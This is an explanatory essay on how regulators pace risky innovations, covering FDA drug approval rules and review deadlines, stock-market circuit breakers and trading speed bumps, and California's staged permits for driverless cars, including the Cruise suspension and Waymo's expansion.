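The United States did not entirely escape thalidomide. Merrell could hand out the drug for research without the FDA's permission, and Seidman reports that over 2.5 million tablets went to 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. At least 624 of the patients were pregnant. Ten women who took these tablets in early pregnancy had deformed babies. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

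Congress changed both rules in 1962. Companies now needed the FDA's explicit approval to sell a drug, and the review had no time limit. They had to show through well-controlled trials that the drug was effective as well as safe. They also had to submit their plans for human trials to the FDA, which could stop or change the trials. The paperwork grew accordingly. Seidman cites an official of the drug company Parke-Davis who reported that it submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938 and slightly more than 72,000 for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968.

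When a regulator is short of time, approval by default lets an unexamined drug go on sale, while requiring positive approval makes patients wait, including those the drug would have helped. People harmed by an unsafe drug are easy to identify, as the thalidomide children were, but those harmed by a delay usually never learn that a treatment existed. A regulator who fears public blame therefore has reason to be too slow.

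The present system uses both defaults. A first trial, in which a few dozen people take the drug under close observation, may begin if the FDA does not object within 30 days, but a company needs the agency's approval before it can sell the drug to millions.

### The drug lag

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) was the first serious attempt to measure the cost of the 1962 law. The economist Sam Peltzman counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs built on a single chemical that nobody had previously marketed. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

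Some of that drop might have happened without the new law. To estimate how much, Peltzman fitted an equation to the figures for 1948 to 1962. It predicted the number of new drugs each year from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. He then applied the equation to later years. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year, roughly 25 more than companies introduced, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

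The loss of 25 drugs a year matters only if some of them would have been useful. Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated claims had been fooling doctors before 1962, demand for a new drug should have dropped as doctors learned how well it worked. He compared demand shortly after a drug's launch with demand four years later and found little difference, so he concluded that doctors had wasted little money on ineffective drugs. In Seidman's summary, Peltzman estimated that the law saved patients roughly $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but cost them $300–400 million a year through fewer new drugs and less information, and another $50 million through weaker competition. Peltzman compared the net loss to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases.

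The prediction rests on only 15 yearly observations. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's equation attributes that fall to market conditions and predicts a recovery, but chemists may instead have been running out of easy discoveries. Drug research also became less productive in Britain in the same decade, without the American law, though the decline was smaller there. Peltzman calculated that American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British companies in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. The law probably caused a large part of the American decline, though not necessarily all of it.

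Peltzman's test for wasted spending is less convincing. It assumes that doctors find out within four years whether a drug works. Seidman points out that without large controlled experiments, a doctor generally learns little from experience and relies heavily on what the manufacturer says. Steady sales could therefore mean that doctors never noticed a drug was ineffective. When the FDA re-examined drugs introduced between 1938 and 1962, it found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. However, when Peltzman repeated his calculation using expert ratings instead of sales figures, he still found a net loss.

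The pharmacologist William Wardell avoided this problem by looking at individual drugs. He listed those introduced in the United States and Britain from 1962 to 1971 and recorded whether each was available in one country or both. The United States lagged well behind Britain, and the gap became known as the drug lag. Because some of the drugs sold only in Britain had clear benefits, Wardell concluded that the stricter law had harmed American patients more than it helped them.

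Wardell's comparison depends on the two countries having regulated drugs similarly before 1962 and on the missing drugs being good, but some were not. Practolol, a heart drug that British doctors prescribed from 1970, damaged some patients' eyes and blinded a few. Its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. American patients never received it, but they also waited longer than British patients for safer drugs of the same type to become available for high blood pressure, so the delay both protected and harmed patients in this one class of medicines.

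Economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster FDA reviews under a 1992 law saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by getting drugs to patients sooner. As an upper limit on the harm, they counted the years of life lost to all drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons, about 56,000. This figure overstates the harm from faster reviews in one way, because some of those drugs would also have passed a slower review, but it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market with new warnings.

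Casey Mulligan's more recent *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that speeding up the approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, for the economy as well as for health. The case is unusual because few treatments would bring so much benefit for each week they became available sooner. The vaccines still went through phase 3 trials, and Pfizer's had more than 43,000 participants. Companies saved time by overlapping the phases and starting manufacturing before they had results, and the FDA authorised the Pfizer vaccine three weeks after the company applied.

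### What deadlines do to the reviewer

Under the 1992 law, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, drug companies agreed to pay fees to fund more FDA staff, and in return the agency accepted target times for its reviews. It aimed to decide on nine out of ten applications within 12 months, or six months for priority drugs, which offer an important advance over existing treatments. In 1997 Congress cut the standard target to 10 months. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

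A review deadline hurries the regulator instead of holding back the developer, as a waiting period does. It is milder than the sixty-day rule of 1938, because a drug does not go on sale if the FDA is late. Instead, the agency risks losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that pay its reviewers.

That penalty changed the timing of FDA approvals. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, analysed 1,034 drugs that the agency approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still under review. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, that chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as high as in the eighth. There was no such peak before the deadlines. Reviewers had a strong incentive to meet the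 deadline, but much less incentive to hurry once they had missed it.

It is harder to establish whether the rush harmed patients. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14 per cent of drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later caused safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of other drugs. FDA economists found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted missing four or five "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on an American drug label, but said that the FDA's own records also lacked many.

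KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected result. Of 88 drugs that the FDA approved close to a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15 per cent (about 13) later received a black box warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5 per cent (about 11) of 226 other drugs. The difference is large, but the counts are so small that a handful of recording errors could change it substantially.

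The 2012 analysis covered a slightly longer period and accounted for the disease each drug treats, how new the treatment was and how experienced the company was. Among 337 drugs, those approved just before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that the problems arose in the final weeks of review, when reviewers settle the wording of the label and the plan for managing risks.

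In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that the 2012 analysis still contained clear errors and left out obvious explanations. With corrected data and additional variables, they found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also challenged the 2008 figures, so both sides had taken part in the earlier dispute.

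The evidence that approvals cluster before deadlines is much stronger than the evidence of harm. The comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which had taken even longer to review, so it is harder to explain the harm by saying that difficult drugs take longer and tend to reach the deadline. A modest loss of safety seems likely, and it could coexist with the large health gains that Philipson and colleagues estimated. Carpenter and colleagues themselves allowed that deadlines might do more good than harm overall.

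If the problem is a rush before the deadline, regulators can address it without abandoning deadlines. Under an agreement that took effect in 2012, the FDA gives reviewers two more months for most entirely new drugs by starting the review period 60 days after the application arrives.

### Accelerated approval

Since 1992 the FDA has also been able to approve a drug for a serious illness based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial. This process, called accelerated approval, postpones part of the testing until after release, so it works only if the company completes the trial and the FDA acts on a bad result.

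In February 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. The confirmatory trial failed in 2019 and the agency proposed withdrawing approval in October 2020, but the manufacturer contested the decision, and the FDA did not withdraw approval until April 2023. Ian Liu and colleagues (2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown that 20 of them helped patients live longer or better. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, so some stayed on the market without such evidence. A law passed in late 2022 lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

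### Reviews in one or two months

In June 2025 the FDA announced the *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, which aims to review selected drugs in one to two months, compared with six months or more in other priority programmes. Companies could qualify by serving one of five national priorities, including unmet medical needs, lower prices and manufacturing in the United States. They submit parts of the application early, and a panel of senior officials meets to discuss the reviewers' recommendations. The legal standard for approval stays the same.

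Even with a two-month review, the programme shortens only the last step of approval. Vioxx would have reached the market four months sooner, but its trials would still have taken four years.

By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, according to McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*. Several, including the first gene therapy for inherited deafness and the first pill of its type for lowering cholesterol, reached patients at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have. But some early approvals were for familiar medicines, such as a higher dose of the weight-loss drug semaglutide, and the FDA did not approve an entirely new molecule through the programme until April 2026. One of the 12, a pancreatic cancer drug, took about as long as breakthrough cancer drugs usually do. Eglovitch (2026),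 in *This Week at FDA*, noted doubts in March about Makary's claims for the programme's speed.

The new targets put pressure on reviewers, as the older deadlines had. Newsday reported that managers told some staff working on an anti-obesity pill that they could skip certain regulatory steps to meet the timetable. In RAPS's *DIA*, Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers". The consumer group CSPI (2026) objected in a letter to the agency that the short timeline endangered patients and that the choice of drugs had become political.

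However, when the FDA announced the first vouchers, it reserved the right to extend reviews beyond these targets, and it soon did so. Reuters reported delays to several drugs. Health policy professor Holly Fernandez Lynch saw the delays as a very good sign, because they meant the agency was still willing to stop and ask whether a product should be on the market.

Unlike in 1992, when the FDA got more reviewers in exchange for faster reviews, this time it had fewer. After a mass departure of staff in 2025, the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, as Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*.

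The programme may already be over. Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no new vouchers since. McGovern cites a Reuters report that the agency has shelved the programme and that career scientists again control the timing for the nine drugs still in it. The health department denies this and says the pilot is continuing while the FDA considers comments from a public hearing in June.

Nobody can yet say whether the fast reviews missed any dangers. The first approval came in December 2025, and dangers can take years to emerge. Merck withdrew Vioxx more than five years after its approval. The number of drugs approved this way is also very small. At the rates in Carpenter's revised 2008 figures, 12 drugs approved without deadline pressure would have 0.6 serious safety problems on average, and 12 approved under it would have 1.8. Even at the higher rate, there is a 14 per cent chance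 of seeing no problems, so finding none would be only weak evidence that one- to two-month reviews are safe.

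## Circuit breakers and speed bumps in stock markets

Even the FDA's fastest reviews take a month or two. Share prices can collapse in minutes, and computers do most of the trading, so officials have no time to meet and decide whether to stop it. Exchanges therefore define emergencies in advance and use software to halt trading when one occurs.

### Market-wide halts

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6 per cent. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady reported the following January that trading had partly broken down by itself as buyers ran out. It wanted planned, coordinated halts because the alternative was "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

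American exchanges adopted their first circuit breakers in 1988 and have had trouble choosing the thresholds ever since. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by exchanges and trading firms, traces the changes. The first rule stopped trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points, about 12 per cent at the time, and for two hours if it fell 400 points. As the Dow rose, these fixed point thresholds became smaller percentages of the index. The exchanges raised them to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but the increase was too small.

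On 27 October 1997 the Dow fell 350 points, only 4.54 per cent, and trading stopped for the first time under these rules. Trading resumed half an hour later, but the Dow dropped another 200 points in 24 minutes, which set off the second halt and closed the market for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, found that the Dow had fallen by 4.54 per cent on 11 earlier days since 1945. They saw little sign that buyers had been running out. In 1998 the exchanges replaced the point thresholds with much higher ones, set at 10, 20 and 30 per cent.

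The present thresholds date from 2012. Computers compare the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, with its previous closing value every second. A fall of 7 per cent stops all trading in American shares and share options for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 per cent stops it for another 15. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 per cent at any time ends trading for the day. After a 15-minute halt, each share's main exchange holds an auction to set a reopening price.

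### The flash crash

The 1998 thresholds failed on 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9 per cent and then recovered most of the loss within minutes. The fall did not reach the 10 per cent threshold, and even if it had, trading would have continued, because after 2:30 p.m. only a 20 per cent fall could stop it.

One automatic halt did occur that afternoon, in Chicago, in a futures contract called the E-mini. Its price follows the S&P 500, and investors use it to bet on the whole market or to protect themselves against a fall. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint report on the crash that September. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length.

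At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

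Kirilenko and colleagues examined the records of individual accounts and found that the 16 busiest high-frequency accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts. The mutual fund's program sold about 35,000 in 13 minutes. The high-frequency traders did not change their behaviour as the price fell, but they had never been willing to hold close to 35,000 contracts. Other traders bought many of the contracts and sold shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market.

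By 2:45:28 p.m. the remaining buy orders for the E-mini covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), then executive chairman of CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange, described the last second of the fall to Congress in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*. The price was just under 1,070 when several sellers pushed it to 1,062. That activated a stop order for 150 contracts, a standing instruction to sell if the price falls to a given level. The sale pushed the price to 1,058.25 and activated another stop order for 150, which lowered it to 1,056. The steepest part of the fall, 12.75 points or about 1.2 per cent, took roughly half a second.

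CME's software had a safeguard against such chains. If stop orders were about to trade more than six points away from the market price, the software paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not execute them. An auction then set a restarting price of 1,056.75. Within three minutes the price rose more than 40 points, to 1,097.

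### Why five seconds could be enough

Five seconds is too short for anyone to work out why a market is collapsing, but the final plunge had lasted only half a second. Prices fell 1.2 per cent in that time because there were too few buyers, not because investors had learned anything that made American companies worth less. The pause kept each forced sale from setting off the next, and it gave traders who thought the price too low time to place orders. The auction then matched all the waiting orders at one price, instead of letting each sale use up the few remaining bids.

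The mutual fund's program, the largest seller, kept selling until about 2:51 p.m., while the price was climbing. The price therefore recovered because buyers returned.

It is less certain that the pause brought buyers back. Duffy credited the pause, but his company had designed it, and by his own account several firms were already buying at 1,056 just before trading stopped. The stock market is a rough comparison, because it had no such pause. Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. Some shares sold for a penny. The pause therefore probably helped, though shares in a single company usually have fewer buyers than the E-mini and might have taken longer to recover anyway.

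The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) did slow trading in some of its shares. Orders then went to other exchanges, which had not slowed down and had fewer buyers. Duffy argued that this made the falls worse. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, had predicted part of this in theory: traders who expect a halt in the main market move to a smaller one, where prices become more erratic.

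The CME's pause also worked without anyone having to know what was causing the crash. The two agencies took nearly five months to publish their explanation, and people still argue about it. The US government later partly blamed Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large orders he intended to cancel. The SEC did not approve the new market-wide thresholds until May 2012, two years after the crash.

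### Price bands on single shares

Exchanges first responded to the penny trades by proposing to pause trading in certain individual shares if the price moved 10 per cent or more within five minutes, Compliance Week reported. Such a pause starts only after somebody has traded at a bad price. The SEC later approved a system called Limit Up-Limit Down, which blocks trades at such prices.

Under this system every share has a price band, and exchanges reject trades outside it. For most large companies the band extends 5 per cent above and below the average price of the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can sell the share for less than $95. When sellers are stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes.

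Because the band follows the recent average, it limits the speed of a fall more than its size. A share can lose a third of its value in a day without triggering a pause if it falls gradually. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* reports that more than 28 per cent of the shares on the NYSE and Nasdaq were paused at least once in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, compared with 1.4 per cent in January.

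### The four halts of March 2020

Trading also stopped across the whole American stock market four times that month, the first such halts since 1997. Each lasted 15 minutes and followed a 7 per cent fall.

| Date in March 2020 | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | End of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
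| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On 16 March the halt came one second after the market opened, before most of the shares in the index had started trading on their main exchange.

The exchanges' software promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds. Staff at CME, the futures exchange, learned of each halt on a conference call and then stopped futures trading by hand, about a minute later. Around 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime.

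The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and price quotes soon became about as steady as on other turbulent days that spring. In 2022, the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, published a study of the same four halts. According to DerivSource, the study found that, on average, share returns steadied and selling pressure eased once trading resumed.

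Exchanges produced or sponsored both studies, and neither could show what would have happened without the halts. Prices are usually most erratic just after the market opens, so on the first three days they would probably have calmed down somewhat anyway. On all four days the index eventually fell by more than 7 per cent. Investors were selling because of a pandemic, and a 15-minute halt could not change that. The halts gave them time to take in the news and find buyers, a more modest benefit than the E-mini's rebound in 2010.

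South Korea has recently had many more halts. Its exchange stops trading for 20 minutes when the main share index, the KOSPI, falls 8 per cent, and again at 15 per cent, and closes for the day at 20 per cent. A 10-minute auction follows each of the shorter halts, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The index fell by 8 per cent on 28 July 2026 and again the next day, when investors were selling chip shares because they doubted that spending on AI would pay off. The second halt was the eighth of the year, according to the Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Silva's *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (2026) reports another on 15 October. The halts may have helped on the day, but they did not stop investors from selling again later.

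### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5 per cent fall in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index reached both thresholds. It reached both again on 7 January, and the market closed for the day less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

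Wang, Kim and colleagues studied both days in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* and found that the halts had failed. One weakness was the narrow gap between the thresholds. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would lock investors in until the next day, so anyone who might need cash had good reason to sell at once. The American rule of 1997 had the same weakness, with the same result.

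The rush to sell before a halt is called the magnet effect, because the threshold seems to pull the price towards it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which the effect arises without panic.

The model has two kinds of investor, one more optimistic about shares than the other. Optimists borrow from pessimists to buy more shares than they could otherwise afford. Suppose an optimist has $100, borrows another $100 and buys $200 worth of shares. When prices fall, she can sell some of them and repay part of the loan before her losses get too large. She cannot sell during a halt, so if the shares halve in value before the market reopens, she loses her entire $100. The safe course is to sell shares and pay off the loan before the halt starts.

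The optimists can sell only to the pessimists, so the price at the moment of the halt is the low price the pessimists are willing to pay. Investors foresee this, so the price starts moving towards the pessimists' valuation as soon as a halt becomes likely. Close to the threshold, bad news lowers the price both directly and by making a halt more likely. Prices swing more widely, trading surges, and the index reaches the threshold more often than it would without a circuit breaker. In a 2017 version of the paper, Chen, Petukhov and Wang also found that the circuit breaker tends to lower share prices.

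Chen and colleagues report that market data support these predictions. In 2016 an SEC advisory panel cited China as a reason to raise the first American threshold back to 10 per cent. The MWCB Working Group later disagreed, pointing out that on 11 March 2020 the index fell 6.07 per cent but did not go on to reach 7. On the four days with halts, it fell past 7 per cent but never reached 13.

That is weak evidence against a magnet effect. The effect should appear in the minutes before a halt, and three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was little earlier trading to study. Under the model, the American rule might still cause less trouble than the Chinese one, because an investor with debts has much less to fear from 15 minutes without trading than from a whole afternoon. The Working Group drew no conclusion about the 20 per cent threshold, which closes the market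 for the day and which no fall has yet reached.

*Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares some market crashes, in which people sell mainly because they expect others to sell, to bank runs. A halt can interrupt a run, but the threat of a halt can also hasten it. The outcome probably depends on how long the halt lasts and how far apart the thresholds are.

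### The race for microseconds

Circuit breakers act only in emergencies. Some economists want to slow trading all the time, because they think exchanges' ordinary rules reward speed too much.

Suppose the E-mini rises in Chicago. A fund in New York that holds the same 500 companies should rise too, but for a fraction of a second some offers to sell it remain at the old price. High-frequency firms race to buy at that price, while the traders who made the offers race to cancel them. Exchanges process messages one at a time in order of arrival, so a lead of a millionth of a second decides who wins. Traders who often lose these races protect themselves by quoting worse prices to everyone.

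Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured these races using stock exchange records that identify losers as well as winners because they include failed attempts to trade or cancel. Each share in the FTSE 100, Britain's main index, had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. They accounted for about a fifth of all trading, and six firms had more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses.

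A typical race was worth about half the smallest amount by which a price can change. Together, the races acted as a tax of about 0.5 basis points, or £5 on every £100,000 of shares traded. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that eliminating them would cut the cost of trading by 17 per cent, and that about $5 billion a year was at stake in the world's stock markets. The global figure is rougher than the others because it is an extrapolation. An ordinary saver would hardly notice the tax, but the races give firms a reason to spend heavily on being slightly faster than one another.

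*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and match them all at once. It would rank the buy orders from the highest price down and the sell orders from the lowest price up, find a price at which supply meets demand, and execute every trade in the batch at that price.

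A firm that is 10 microseconds faster than its rivals would then benefit only if the news arrived in the last 10 microseconds of the interval. With intervals of a tenth of a second, that happens one time in 10,000. Otherwise, both firms' orders reach the same auction. If several firms want to buy at an outdated price, they have to outbid each other, which raises the price to its new level. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues added that batching should make small flash crashes less likely, because traders would offer to buy and sell more at each price.

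### What happened when exchanges added delays

No large American stock exchange has replaced continuous trading with batch auctions, but some have tried a simpler delay, known as a speed bump. IEX, which became a US stock exchange in 2016, sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. That is at least 35 times the most common duration of a trading race in London.

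IEX's delay works because prices from other markets reach the exchange's own computers without passing through the coil. Many investors ask IEX to keep their orders in line with the best price elsewhere. When that price changes, IEX can update those orders before a faster trader's order gets through the coil. Delaying everyone equally would not change who trades first, since the first order into the coil is also the first out.

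Critics replied that such delays make the displayed prices less reliable, because an offer can change while a buyer's order is still in the coil. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, sued the SEC for approving an IEX order type that relied on the delay, and lost in a federal appeals court in 2022. Duffy had objected more broadly in 2010, telling Congress that high-frequency traders narrow the gap between buying and selling prices and that restrictions might drive them abroad.

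Other delays have had mixed results. In 2015 a Canadian exchange, TSX Alpha, began holding up most orders for one to three milliseconds but exempted traders who posted new offers, so they could withdraw an offer before a delayed order reached it. Haoming Chen, Sean Foley, Michael Goldstein and Thomas Ruf found that this protected traders on Alpha but raised costs on other Canadian exchanges. NYSE American, a smaller exchange owned by the NYSE's parent company, copied IEX's delay in 2017 and dropped it in 2019. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds until it switched to continuous trading in March 2020.

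None of these cases tests the full proposal by Budish and colleagues, which was to change how exchanges in general work. A delay on only one exchange can push the most troublesome orders onto its competitors, as apparently happened in Canada. Exchanges have little reason to make the general change themselves, because they earn money by selling the fastest connections. Slowing the traders might not have prevented the flash crash, which began with one very large sale and a shortage of buyers.

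### Why markets are easy to slow

Each share trades on a limited number of exchanges, all of which receive the same halt message, so a trader who wants to keep trading during a halt has few places to do so. The exceptions have caused trouble, as when orders moved away from the NYSE in 2010.

Markets also provide a live measure of the danger. Software recalculates the S&P 500 every second from public prices, and few people dispute whether it has fallen 7 per cent. Choosing the threshold is harder, and the American exchanges have changed theirs repeatedly since 1988. They could learn from each attempt because a badly chosen threshold halted trading for an afternoon at worst.

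Mistakes in trading are often reversible. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled the roughly 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, and in March 2020 they cancelled about 5,000 options trades that went through after the halts had begun. Cancelling trades harms some people, such as someone who bought a share at a very low price and had already resold it at a normal one, but it limits the damage when a halt comes too late.

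The SEC can impose the same rule on every American stock exchange. Its authority does not extend to futures, so news of the 2020 halts reached Chicago's futures market by conference call. The two markets have since changed their rules so that futures resume trading five minutes before shares, which helps traders judge what the shares are worth.

Finally, a short halt does very little harm. Someone who cannot sell a share at 10:00 still owns it at 10:15, and no competitor gains a lead in the meantime, because the halt stops everyone at once and ends at a set time.

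## Driverless cars: permits that expand in stages

Nobody can undo a collision between a car and a pedestrian the way a stock exchange can cancel a bad trade the same day, so California lets companies put driverless cars on public roads in stages, much as the FDA lets drug companies test medicines on growing numbers of patients. In August 2023, Cruise and Waymo won the right to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. Cruise lost its permits within three months, while Waymo has since expanded across the state and far beyond it.

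### Two agencies and four steps

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car is safe enough for public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses ride-hailing and limousine companies, decides whether the car may carry paying passengers. The table gives the main requirements for ordinary cars since the DMV revised its rules in April 2026.

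| Step | Agency | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | DMV | Insurance and trained test drivers |
| Driverless testing | DMV | 50,000 test miles with a safety driver, and a plan for dealing with police and firefighters |
| Public deployment | DMV | 50,000 driverless test miles, and a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough) |
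| Paid driverless rides | CPUC | A DMV deployment permit and a passenger safety plan |

Companies with a pilot permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) can carry passengers during the testing steps but cannot charge them, according to the commission's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*.

A permit for driverless cars also specifies an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the car may drive itself: the area, type of road, speed, hours and weather. Waymo's current domain covers day and night driving in rain, fog and hail, and excludes little except widespread snow or ice, according to Electrek (2026).

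Few companies reach the later permit stages. In June 2026, 36 companies had permits to test with a safety driver and six had received permits to test without one, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Waymo was the only company running a driverless service under a deployment permit.

An early permit stage can expose a fault while few cars have it. In October 2021 a Pony.AI test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the DMV quickly revoked the company's driverless permit. A diagnostic check had wrongly flagged a tiny rounding error as an error in the car's location and shut down the driving software, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The company corrected the code and recalled three vehicles.

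### Cruise in San Francisco

By the summer of 2023, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was giving free driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. It could charge for them only in some areas, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, could give free driverless rides across the city but could not charge for them. On 10 August, the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3–1 to let both companies charge at any hour.

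The vote gave both companies a reason to run more driverless cars, though it opened no new streets to them. Cruise then had 300 cars in the city at night and 100 by day, and Waymo had 250, according to Axios' *Robotaxis can now charge for 24/7 rides in San Francisco* (2023). The new permits set no limit on fleet size. Wind Newspaper's *Full autonomous ride-hailing services coming to San Francisco with state PUC's approval* reported that San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, objected to the lack of a limit six days after the vote, when he asked the CPUC to pause its decision.

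The earlier stage had already shown that driverless cars commonly stalled in traffic. In January the county's transportation authority had asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's application, citing emergency calls about cars that stayed stopped for minutes or hours. But the CPUC's requirements mainly concerned passenger safety, and the stalled cars mostly endangered or delayed other people. The commission also lacked good evidence on crashes. In the California Public Utilities Commission's *CPUC Approves Permits for Cruise and Waymo to Charge Fares* (2023), Commissioner John Reynolds conceded that there was not yet enough data "to judge AVs against the standard human drivers are setting".

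Within days of the vote, Cruise's cars blocked emergency workers and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal options were to suspend or revoke Cruise's permit. It negotiated instead, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet.

On the night of 2 October a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later explained that its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which the car was supposed to pull out of traffic. The woman survived with serious injuries.

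Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. By the DMV's account, the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and nobody mentioned that it had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full recording on 13 October. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had meant to play all of it but a poor internet connection had probably prevented officials from seeing the end. The firm also found that Cruise's staff knew about the dragging and failed to point it out.

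On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped running driverless cars nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change their software. It later admitted filing a false report with federal regulators and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

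The suspension came 22 days after the collision. For half that time the DMV did not have the full recording, because it depended on the company for the evidence. This fault had harmed only one person, partly because the fleet was still small. However, the staged system had not kept the simpler problem of stalled cars from growing, even though city officials had reported it seven months before the vote.

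### Waymo's expansion

Waymo added territory in California in three further steps. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026), a decision by CPUC staff, gives the dates.

| Area added | DMV approval | CPUC approval | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 50 |
| San José and more of the Peninsula | 17 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 63 |
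| Further parts of northern and southern California | 21 November 2025 | 14 August 2026 | 266 |

Waymo itself was responsible for 68 of the last 266 days, because it did not apply to the CPUC until late January. The agency also asked for more information about how Waymo keeps children from riding alone and protects riders during large disruptions.

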